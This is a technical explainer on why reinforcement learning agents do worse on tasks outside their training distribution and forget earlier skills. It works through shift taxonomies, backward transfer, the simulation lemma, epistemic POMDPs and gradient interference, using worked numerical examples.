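# How reinforcement learning agents degrade on tasks far from their training distribution

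## What it means for a trained agent to meet an unfamiliar task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and steer simulated cars. People often use a trained agent in situations its training didn't cover. The agent may do badly at the unfamiliar task, and it may afterwards do worse at tasks it had already mastered. These two problems have different causes, and researchers can study one without measuring the other.

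### States, actions and rewards

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state. For an agent that drives to an address, the state includes the car's position, the road layout and the other traffic. The agent seldom sees all of this. It receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which is usually a neural network whose internal numbers, the weights, change during training. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. When the agent cannot see the whole state, the policy uses observations instead of s.

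Training aims at a high return, which is the reward added up over time. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form, in which the return from step t is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

Here R is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the driving agent receives a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.99, an arrival after 50 steps gives a return of about 0.61 and an arrival after 100 steps gives about 0.37. A policy that maximises the return will therefore take the shorter route, even though nobody programmed it to.

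A Markov decision process describes one task exactly. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a probability for each starting state, a transition rule and a reward function. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For example, one task might be to reach an address in a particular town, with that town's streets and traffic and a reward for arriving. An episode is a single run at a task, from start to finish.

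### The training distribution and the city agent

Developers usually train an agent on many tasks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this setting as a contextual Markov decision process, a collection of tasks in which each task has a label c, called the context, and each label has a probability p(c). The context stays the same within an episode and can change between episodes. The agent's expected return over the collection is the average of its expected returns on the tasks, weighted by p(c). In Procgen, a suite of video games that OpenAI built to test generalization, the context is the number from which the program generates a level. The usual procedure is to train an agent on 200 equally weighted levels and then test it on the full range of levels.

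Suppose one navigation agent does 95% of its training in cities and 5% in the country, and a second trains only in cities. An agent's training distribution is the set of tasks it trains on and how often each appears. Country navigation is outside the second agent's distribution. It is technically inside the first agent's, but country tasks are so rare there that a poor score on them barely changes the average, so it is reasonable to call them out-of-distribution too. A city the agent has never visited is a milder case, because the street plan is new but the kind of task is familiar, as with an unseen Procgen level.

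### What can differ between city and country

"Unfamiliar" covers several kinds of difference. Wibowo and colleagues sort them by splitting one step of interaction into the parts that generate it:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, the factors give the probabilities of the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. They define a distributional shift as a change in at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors. The state factor is a separate source of shift only at the start of an episode, because the transition rule produces every later state. They also ran a small experiment, changing one source of shift at a time in a gridworld, a simulated board of 30 by 30 cells on which an agent looks for a target among ten obstacles.

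| Source of shift | How country could differ from city | Change in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Long lanes and few junctions in place of a street grid | Agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom |
| Observations | A different camera, mounted higher on the vehicle | View shifts by one cell in both directions |
| Execution of the policy | A cheaper on-board computer that rounds the network's numbers | Rounding of the numbers that decide the action |
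| Dynamics | Gravel, on which the same braking takes longer to stop the car | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Rewards | A larger penalty for a long detour | Different rewards for moving, colliding and arriving |

Moving from city to country would probably change several of these at once. How a change is classified also depends on what counts as part of the state. In their driving example, Kirk and colleagues place weather and lighting under observations. Wibowo and colleagues treat any layout or appearance that stays fixed from the start of an episode as a starting state, and reserve observation shift for changes such as a new camera angle. The execution category is narrower than its name suggests. If the policy selects a left turn and the car skids, the shift is in the dynamics, because the policy selected the same action as before.

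The gridworld experiments tested several learning methods, including two common ones: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly in limited steps. The environment changed after episode 250, and the agents kept learning for another 150 episodes. When the obstacles began to move, DQN's average success rate fell from 0.96 in the 50 episodes before the change to 0.80 in the 150 after it, while PPO's fell from 0.73 to 0.46. When the view shifted instead, DQN's rate fell to 0.44 and PPO's rose slightly to 0.76. The exact figures matter little, because this is one toy environment with five runs per condition and wide variation between runs. But the ranking of the two methods reversed with the source of the shift, so a claim that an agent is "robust to unfamiliar tasks" means little unless it specifies the sources of shift.

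A change can happen between training and use, as when a company trains an agent in cities and then sends it to the country. Wibowo and colleagues call this out-of-distribution generalisation. A change can also happen during use, as when a flood closes half the roads in a district where the agent is already working and learning. They call this non-stationarity, and the gridworld experiment is an example of it. The same agent can face both. In either case, a shift is a change in the agent's conditions, not a change that its own learning makes to its policy.

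### Measuring failure on the new task

New-task failure is the gap between an agent's performance on an out-of-distribution task and some reference, such as its performance on the training tasks. Kirk and colleagues use that reference to define the generalisation gap as expected return on the training tasks minus expected return on the test tasks. They recommend it only as a supplement to the test score. The gap can mislead on its own, because an agent that acts at random on every task has a gap of about zero, and the size of the gap means little if the training and test tasks use different reward scales.

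An agent may also do worse on a new task because the task is harder. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to park a simulated car in perpendicular, diagonal and parallel spaces. A PPO agent trained only on parallel parking levelled off at a success rate of around 60%, even after a million steps. An agent trained on perpendicular parking that scored 50% at parallel parking would therefore be close to what PPO could achieve on that task, even if it scored far higher on perpendicular spaces.

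Comparing the agent with a specialist, an agent trained only on the new task, helps separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the difficulty of the task. Suppose an agent trained in cities reaches 90% of addresses in cities and 30% in the country, while a country specialist reaches 85% in the country. New-task failure is then 60 points measured against the training tasks and 55 measured against the specialist. If the specialist reached only 40%, failure measured against it would be 10 points, and most of the 60-point drop would be due to the difficulty of country navigation. Published figures use both references, and the results can differ widely.

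### Measuring regression

Regression is a fall in performance on tasks that the agent had already mastered. To measure it one has to go back to the old tasks and test again. The most common summary is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced for image classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks. After the learner finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on all of them. If R(i, j) is the score on task j after training on task i, and there are T tasks in all, then

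BWT = [ (R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + (R(T,2) − R(2,2)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1)) ] / (T − 1)

Each bracket takes the final score on an earlier task and subtracts the score from the moment when the agent had just learned it. The last task drops out because nothing comes after it. With invented scores for the navigation agent, which now goes on to train in the country, the table has two rows:

| Time of test | City score | Country score |
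|---|---|---|
| After city training | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| After later country training | 0.60 | 0.80 |

There is only one earlier task, so backward transfer is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. The first row alone gives the new-task failure, a drop of 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 from the score on the training tasks. The average of the two scores still rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the agent had improved.

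Lopez-Paz and Ranzato equate large negative backward transfer with catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of old skills when a network learns something else. Reinforcement learning researchers have since adopted the measure. Nolle and colleagues trained a PPO agent on four parking tasks in turn and found backward transfer of −0.904. Success rates run from 0 to 1, so the agent lost nearly everything it had learned about the earlier spaces. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that backward transfer is sometimes described as negative forgetting, so forgetting of 0.3 in one paper and backward transfer of −0.3 in another may be the same result.

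*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) objects that the measure is an average, so gains on some old tasks cancel losses on others. The measure also uses performance just after each task was learned as its baseline, which may not be the baseline a user cares about.

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested software that plans the path of a self-driving car. Their planners learn by imitating recorded expert driving, not by reinforcement learning, but backward transfer, the change in performance on a task after it has been learned, is calculated the same way. They started with a stand-in for the version in service and updated it on seven groups of driving scenarios in turn. For the planner PlanTF, backward transfer averaged −0.007 over twelve runs on a driving score between 0 and 1, which is indistinguishable from no change. Yet the final planners scored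 0.135 lower than the starting version. Most of that loss happened before each group counted as learned, so backward transfer didn't include it. The near-zero average also hid changes on individual scenarios. In 576 retests of scenarios from earlier groups, the planners failed 116 that they had previously passed and passed 117 that they had previously failed.

Researchers can measure failure on new tasks and regression on earlier ones in the same study. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models that continue training by reinforcement learning, defines one score for the loss on earlier tasks and another for success on held-out tasks that the training sequence never includes. Both scores are needed because an agent may keep all its old skills and still fail at unfamiliar tasks, or succeed at unfamiliar tasks while losing old skills.

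### Why regression needs a channel

An agent with fixed weights and no memory between tasks can fail badly at an unfamiliar task, but the attempt cannot make it worse at familiar ones. Its expected return on a city task depends only on the task and its policy. A thousand failed trips in the country change neither, so its expected return is the same when it goes back to the city.

Measured scores will still vary by chance. If the true success rate is 90% and each test has 100 trips, the standard error is three percentage points, so a fall from 91% to 87% on retesting is not evidence that the agent has become worse.

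A fixed agent can still adjust its behavior within an episode if its policy keeps a hidden state, a running summary of recent observations inside the network. Kirk and colleagues allow this kind of adjustment, and the agent still counts as fixed here as long as the system clears the hidden state before the next task begins.

Experience of a new task can make an agent worse at an old one only if it changes something in the agent that affects its next attempt at the old task. The best-known example is a change to the weights. If an agent that learned to drive in the city keeps learning in the country, the updates change weights that its city driving also depends on. In the parking experiments, the PPO agent's success at perpendicular parking dropped sharply after training moved on to diagonal spaces.

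Memory can have the same effect even when the weights don't change. A driving agent that never resets its hidden state still carries a summary of empty lanes when it reaches a town. Other agents write notes or past examples to an external store and consult them later. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with such stores and kept the weights fixed, so no reinforcement learning took place during the test. When the models were retested on earlier problems with later versions of the memory, forgetting generally increased with the number of memory updates in between. One simple design, which keeps only the most recent examples, could do worse on old problems once those had dropped out of its window. This damage is easier to undo than damage to the weights, because clearing the store restores the original agent, while undoing changes to the weights requires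 a saved copy.

The agent in the car is fixed between releases. It changes only when developers collect records from the country, train it further and release a new version, so any regression arrives all at once with the update. Li and colleagues' planners lost performance through this kind of retraining.

An agent can avoid forgetting earlier tasks by storing the parameters for each task separately. Most of the methods compared in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) do this and are given the task's identity, so their forgetting is zero by construction. The two methods without such storage both forgot a considerable amount. The methods with separate storage assume that something tells the agent which task it is in, and a car on the edge of town may have no such signal.

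Changing an agent's parameters to learn a new task can make it worse at old ones, but doesn't have to. Sanati and colleagues prove that a learner that uses exact Bayesian inference, the ideal rule for combining old evidence with new, changes its parameters with every observation yet forgets nothing by their measure. Neural networks trained in the usual way fall short of that ideal, but networks can still get better at old tasks by learning new ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato stored some examples from each old task and blocked updates that would have made the network worse on them. On a series of rotated handwritten digits, their method reached a backward transfer (the average change in accuracy on old tasks after learning later ones) of +0.05, against −0.08 for an ordinary network.

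### When the old task has changed

An agent's score in the city may also fall because the city has changed. New one-way streets will lower the success rate of a fixed agent. In the gridworld experiment, DQN's score fell from 0.96 on the original grid to 0.44 on an altered one. This drop measures how the agent coped with the alteration, not whether it could still solve the original grid.

Saved copies of an agent help a developer tell whether its score fell because the agent got worse or because the environment changed. Suppose the city score drops from 0.90 to 0.70 over a year in which the agent kept learning and the city rebuilt many of its junctions. The developer runs last year's agent on today's streets, and it scores 0.80. The new junctions then account for 0.10 of the loss, and changes in the agent account for the other 0.10. In a simulator, the developer can also test directly for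 regression by running today's agent in last year's city. That test is impossible on real roads because last year's city no longer exists, so a developer who kept no earlier version of the agent cannot divide the loss between the two causes.

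## What theory says about failure on the new task

An agent can fail on country tasks even when its training worked as intended, because those tasks count for very little in the average that training maximises.

### The weighted training objective

For the agent that does 95% of its training in cities, training maximises

J(π) = 0.95 · J_city(π) + 0.05 · J_country(π)

where J_city and J_country are the policy's expected returns on the two kinds of task. Now take a junction that produces the same observation in both settings. Action A is right in the city and action B is right in the country. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. A policy that picks A with probability q scores q in the city and 1 − q in the country, so

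J = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.90q

The objective is highest at q = 1, where the agent always chooses A and scores 0.95 on average but 0 in the country. Longer training only pushes q closer to 1. Training on equal shares of city and country wouldn't solve the problem, because every value of q would then score 0.5. The agent needs another clue, such as a memory of the fields it has just driven past.

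With such a clue, a policy could score 1 in both settings, but learning to use it would raise the average by only 0.05. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this weak incentive for agents that can observe which task they are in, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On most training tasks, a simpler substitute goal leads to the same behavior as the intended one, but on a share α of them the two goals conflict. Training in practice stops short of the best possible score by an amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best training score pursues the substitute goal everywhere. An agent that treats every road as a city road loses at most 0.05 on average, so training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.05 could produce that agent.

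The theorem shows only that this failure can happen, because it doesn't predict which of the near-best policies training will find. In the accompanying experiments, a simulated mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another set of mazes, where the decoy was a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

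Abdel Sadek and colleagues also analyse a different objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is how far a policy's return on a task falls short of the best possible return, and the objective is to minimise expected regret on the mix of tasks that makes it largest. A policy within ε of the optimum on this objective is also within ε of the best return on every mix of the available tasks, so the country no longer counts for only 5%. The guarantee covers only tasks that the training simulator can produce, and this version of it requires that the agent can tell the tasks apart. At the ambiguous junction, regret is 1 − q in the city and q in the country, so the minimax choice is q = 0.5, which is wrong half the time in both.

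### How errors compound

A trip involves many decisions, so a small rise in the error rate can make most trips fail. If a trip needs 20 independent decisions and each is right with probability p, the whole trip succeeds with probability p²⁰. This is about 82% at an error rate of 1% and about 12% at 10%, so an agent that still makes nine out of ten decisions correctly in the country would fail on most of its trips.

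Real errors are seldom independent, and agents can sometimes correct them. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models on chains of operations on simulated web services. If errors were independent, the models would have succeeded on 41% of the chains with 20 subtasks, but they succeeded on 74%, excluding chains that no model completed. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that run for many steps, accordingly treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law.

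Whether an agent fails depends heavily on how well it recovers from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step, a contaminated run recovers with probability r and fails for good with probability b, so the chance that it recovers before it fails is r / (r + b). If b is 0.05, that chance is 90% when r is 0.45 and 50% when r is 0.05. An unfamiliar task can both increase errors and make recovery harder.

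In the worst case, an agent never recovers from its first error. Theorists have studied this case mainly in imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's recorded actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains a result that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. An imitator that errs with probability ε at each state makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses the reward for the remaining H − t + 1 of its H steps. Over 50 steps with ε = 0.001, it loses about 1.25 steps' worth of reward on average, compared with 0.05 if each error lost only one step's reward. For small ε, the expected loss grows with εH², so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it. The 2020 paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth on every problem without further assumptions.

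How errors compound depends on the type of action. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding appears milder when the agent chooses from a list of discrete actions, and a different training loss may then remove the extra error from longer trips. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in certain control problems with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

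These theorems don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because an imitator has data only from states the expert reached, while a reinforcement learning agent practises in the states its own mistakes lead to and can learn to recover from those mistakes. But it learns to recover on the training tasks, and its mistakes in the country may lead to states that don't occur on any city trip.

### The simulation lemma

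The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much a fixed policy's return can change when the environment changes. It applies to two environments that have the same states, actions and rewards, with rewards between 0 and 1, but different dynamics. The difference in dynamics is measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If a car never skids on asphalt but skids 1% of the time on gravel, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.01. The largest such distance over all states and actions is denoted ε.

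Write V(s) for the policy's expected return from state s in the old environment and V̂(s) for its expected return in the new one. Let P(s′ | s) and P̂(s′ | s) be the probabilities of the next state under the policy. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The immediate rewards are equal, so they cancel on subtraction:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′)

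Both sums run over the next states s′. Let Δ be the largest difference between V and V̂ at any state. The first term is then at most γΔ. In the second term, V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the return from earning 1 at every step forever. Its average under two distributions that are ε apart can differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Hence

Δ ≤ γΔ + γε/(1 − γ), and so Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, and the highest possible return is 100. The lemma therefore guarantees almost nothing when a change affects one transition in a hundred.

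Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the recursion. It allows another ε of probability to go astray at every step, including from runs that have already diverged, and over a long run this adds up to more than the total probability. They track the overlap between the two distributions of states, which after t steps is still at least (1 − ε)^t. With unchanged rewards, their bound is

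Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

For the same numbers, this bound is about 49.7 instead of 99. No smaller bound can hold in general, because the loss equals the bound in a simple example. In the old environment, a car earns 1 at every step forever. In the new one, it has a 1% chance at each step of sliding into a ditch, where it earns nothing from then on. Its expected return falls from 100 to about 50.3.

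These results are upper bounds that assume the worst change at every state, so the actual loss may be smaller or zero. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the difference in return as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the states that the policy visits, so a flooded road that the agent never takes adds nothing to the sum.

The lemma also compares only the same policy's performance in the old and new environments. Comparing it with the best policy for the new environment is harder, because that may be a different policy. Lobel and Parr show that an agent that is optimal in the old environment falls short of the best policy for the new one by at most twice their bound. In the example, twice the bound is 99.5 out of 100, so the guarantee is again almost useless.

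### The epistemic POMDP

The simulation lemma assumes that whoever does the calculation knows the new environment, but the agent has to act without that knowledge. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that this ignorance turns a fully visible task into a partly hidden one, which they call an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the whole state. "Epistemic" means that the agent's lack of knowledge hides the state.

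Their example is a robot that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy there. But a new zoo has a new map. If the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better policy in new zoos, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

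The training data D are consistent with many environments, and a probability distribution P(M | D) describes how plausible each environment M is. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP takes place in an environment sampled from this distribution, and the agent isn't told which one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return on the new task, provided that the prior distribution behind P(M | D) is correct. The best policy for generalization is therefore the one with the highest average return across the possible environments, weighted by their plausibility.

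That policy can be quite different from the best policy for any one of them. One of their proofs uses two possible worlds. "Switch" gives a reward of 1 per step in the first world, which has probability 0.95, and −c per step in the second. "Stay" gives 0 in both. Always switching is optimal with probability 0.95, but its expected reward per step is 0.95 − 0.05c, which is negative once c exceeds 19. With c = 39, it loses 1 per step on average. An agent that acts at random loses half as much, and one that always stays loses nothing.

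In a second construction, the two worlds are equally likely and there are two ways to switch. Each gives a reward of 1 in one world and −2 in the other, for an average of −0.5 per step. For an agent without memory, staying is best, even though it is not the best action in either world. Averaging or voting among specialists for the separate worlds would not produce this policy.

An agent with memory can do better, because its experience during an episode helps it work out which world it is in. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent guesses what an image shows until it is right, and loses a point for each wrong guess. They trained DQN, the value-estimating method from the gridworld experiment, on 10,000 images. On a new image, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the 20-step limit. If it repeated a wrong guess on 10%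 of images, its average penalty would be 2 points per image. With ten labels, an agent that rules out each wrong answer makes at most nine mistakes, so if its first guess were wrong on the same 10% of images, its average penalty would be at most 0.9. Both agents perform equally well on the training images, where the first guess is always right.

Adding randomness to the agent's actions isn't a general remedy. Suppose a branching road has ten junctions in a row, and the destination is at either the far left or the far right. An agent without memory should pick a side at random at the first junction and then keep to it, which gets it to the destination on half of its attempts. If it picks at random at all ten junctions, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. The useful amount of randomness depends on what the agent doesn't know at each point, and standard methods that encourage random exploration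 don't measure this.

The constructions show that a policy optimal on the training tasks can be arbitrarily bad on new ones, but not that it usually is. They also assume that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, which isn't true when the agent trained only in cities reaches the countryside.

### Learning with a wrong prior

An agent that learns during use starts with some expectation of which tasks it may face. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculate how much reward an agent can lose when its prior is wrong. They work mainly with bandits, which are problems with a fixed set of actions whose average rewards the agent must learn. Their main example is Thompson sampling,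 which at each step draws one environment from the agent's current beliefs, takes the action that would be best in it, and updates the beliefs with the reward received.

Let H be the number of steps, B the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions, and TV the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's. The wrong prior then costs at most

2 · H² · TV · B

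The proof has two steps. First, a wrong prior affects every choice, and together these effects shift the distribution of whole episodes by at most 2H · TV. Second, an episode that turns out differently can lower the total reward by at most HB.

Since no agent can lose more than HB in total, the bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2H), which is 0.025 for 20 steps. If the agent's prior covers only city tasks and it now faces only country tasks, the two distributions have no overlap and TV is 1. With H = 20 and B = 1, the bound is 800, although the largest possible loss is 20.

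The bound is close to tight when errors in the prior are small. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about H² · TV / 2, within a factor of four of the upper bound when B is 1. The construction requires TV to be much smaller than 1/H, so it doesn't cover priors that don't overlap.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each environment by the probability of the observations in that environment, so a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. An agent that gives the country a 5% chance can recover quickly, since a single observation that is 19 times as likely in the country brings the odds to even. Given enough time, even a tiny prior probability for the true environment, known informally as a "grain of truth," can be enough for the agent to recover, but a short task may end before it does.

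An agent can still succeed when the training and test environments have zero overlap. Suppose every training city has a braking distance of 10.0 metres and every country road one of 10.1. The two sets of environments have no member in common, so the total variation between the priors is 1, yet a city policy would probably work nearly as well on the country roads. Total variation counts only identical environments as overlap, however similar the others are. The simulation lemma, which compares the dynamics directly, can give a useful guarantee in such a case.

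### Bounds for meta-reinforcement learning

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent over many tasks so that it learns to adapt quickly to another one. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives upper bounds for the case where test tasks come from a different distribution. The bounds limit the average return on the training tasks minus the expected return on the test tasks, after adaptation in both cases. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is a sum of three terms:

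√(2D)/(1 − γ) + √(2I₁/n)/(1 − γ) + √(2I₂)/(1 − γ)

D is the KL divergence from the training distribution to the test distribution, a measure of how far apart they are. I₁ measures how much the agent's shared parameters depend on which n training tasks it received, and the second term shrinks as n grows. I₂ measures how much information the adapted policies retain, on average, about their individual tasks. The third term can remain positive even with unlimited training tasks and no distribution shift.

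The highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so the first term alone makes the bound useless once D reaches 0.5. If an agent trains only in cities and 20% of its test tasks are in the country, D is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, and the first term is 67% of that maximum. But if the agent did as well as before in the cities and earned nothing in the country, it would lose at most 20% of the maximum. With an even mix of city and country test tasks, D is about 0.69, so the bound guarantees nothing. If all test tasks are in the country, D is infinite, even for the agent that spent 5% of its training there, because the test includes no city tasks.

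Liu's analysis can still help identify where a shift comes from, because it bounds D by the sum of two parts, one for the starting states and one for the dynamics and rewards. The second part grows with the length of the episode. Simchowitz and colleagues' bound instead combines all differences between environments into one number.

A separate bound applies when an agent is trained on a broad range of tasks and tested on a narrow subset. It limits the gap between performance on the relevant training tasks and performance on new tasks of the same kind, and has the number of relevant training tasks in its denominator. If the test tasks are set in the country, adding thousands of city tasks may not improve the guarantee, and can even weaken it, unless the number of country tasks also rises. The agent's actual performance may still improve even if the guarantee does not.

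### When failure is unavoidable

When an upper bound becomes too loose to be informative, the agent may or may not fail. To prove that it must fail, a theorist typically describes two situations that training cannot distinguish. For example, two possible worlds might have identical cities but differ at country junctions, where action A is right in one world and action B in the other. An agent that trains only in cities receives the same data in both worlds, so any given learning method chooses A in the country with the same probability q in both. It is right with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other, which averages 0.5 however much it trains in cities and however large its network is.

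Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, likewise conclude that an agent needs further training in the target environment to perform well there. They also prove that training on other environments first improves the efficiency of this later training by at most a constant factor in the long run, although it can help more when the agent has little time in the target environment.

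Generalization can be very difficult even when tasks look almost alike. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) considers tasks of H steps in which the total reward is at most 1. Its version of the simulation lemma bounds the difference in a fixed policy's return between two tasks by H times the sum of the largest difference in rewards and the largest difference in dynamics. If both differences are far below 1/H, a policy that is nearly optimal on one task is nearly optimal on all of them.

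The situation changes sharply when tasks differ by about 1/H. Malik and colleagues construct tasks with identical, deterministic dynamics and rewards that differ by about this much. Each task is easy to solve separately, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Yet any algorithm may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with H to find a policy whose average return is within 0.25 of the best simple policy's. The construction is a branching tree of routes, and the small differences in reward hide the one route that works in every task. With two actions and 100 steps, the tree has about 10³⁰ routes. This is a worst case, and the proof does not imply that navigation tasks resemble it.

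### Assumptions that allow generalization

A stronger similarity between tasks removes this difficulty. Malik and colleagues require one policy to be nearly optimal on every task from every state, including states the policy would never reach. Their algorithm finds a policy that performs well on average with a manageable number of trials if the tasks also share deterministic dynamics. The rewards can differ between tasks as long as one policy remains nearly optimal for all of them in this sense. A rule such as "take the shortest open road to the destination" might come close to meeting this condition in both city and country, though real traffic isn't deterministic.

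*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) instead assumes that dynamics and rewards vary smoothly with some measurable feature of the task, such as how slippery a road is. An engineer could then use data from one road surface to estimate what would happen on slightly more slippery ones, and train the agent on those estimates. The estimates are accurate only near the training task, so this method suits gradual changes better than a new kind of junction where a different action is right.

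*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for agents that learn from recorded data and then face new environments without further training. It shows that the guarantees fail if the learner doesn't know which environment each record came from. The proofs also assume that training and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution, so they don't cover an agent that trains only in cities and then works in the country.

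## What theory says about losing old skills

An agent that trains in the city and then in the country uses the same weights for both tasks. How much of its city skill it loses depends largely on how the two tasks are related.

### Interference between gradients

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. A loss, L, measures the network's error on a task. Its gradient, g, has one number for each weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, a step on the country task changes the city loss by about

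ΔL_city ≈ −η g_city · g_country = −η |g_city| |g_country| cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The step lowers the city loss if φ is below 90 degrees and raises it if φ is above 90 degrees. For example, if g_city is (2, 0) and g_country is (−1, 1), the angle is 135 degrees and the product is −2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the country step raises the city loss by about 0.02.

In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call it transfer when the loss gradients of two examples have a positive dot product, and interference when the dot product is negative. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, except that gradient steps increase expected return instead of reducing a loss. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same dot product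 and notes that it can compare single samples, tasks or whole data distributions.

If two tasks depend on entirely different weights, the dot product of their gradients is zero. The tasks then can't interfere with each other, but learning one can't help with the other either. Elastic weight consolidation reduces forgetting by penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, which gives up some of this shared learning. Riemer and colleagues instead added a term to the training objective that favors gradients pointing the same way.

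The formula is accurate only for small steps. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows that removing the part of an update that lies along the old tasks' gradients still leaves a change of order η². This remainder matters for an agent that has mastered the city, because g_city is then close to zero and the formula predicts almost no change from the first country step. The damage builds up over many steps. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore measures how much an update changes the agent's prediction errors on stored experience. In its experiments, training for aligned gradients reduced interference less than methods that reduced this measured change.

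### An example with two weights

The total damage can be calculated using a model with only two weights. The model multiplies each of its two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. The city task has one input, (1, 0), with a correct output of 1, and training has produced the weights (1, 0). The country task has one input, (cos t, sin t), which lies at an angle t to the city input, and its correct output is cos t + sin t. The weights (1, 1) give the correct output for both inputs, so the same model can solve both tasks.

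Now the model trains on the country task alone. The gradient of the squared error always lies along the country input, so the weights move only in that direction and stop when the country output is right. The output has to rise by sin t, which takes the weights to

(1, 0) + sin t · (cos t, sin t) = (1 + sin t cos t, sin² t)

The city output is now 1 + sin t cos t, so the squared city error is sin² t cos² t. At 0 degrees, the model already solves the country task, so training changes nothing. At 90 degrees, training changes only the second weight, which doesn't affect the city output. At 45 degrees, the weights end at (1.5, 0.5) and the city output is 1.5. Training doesn't continue to (1, 1), because the country data contain no information about the city.

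If the correct country output is instead −1, the output must fall by 1 + cos t, and the city error becomes (1 + cos t)² cos² t.

| Angle between inputs | City error, country target cos t + sin t | City error, country target −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 4 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 2.61 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| 60° | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
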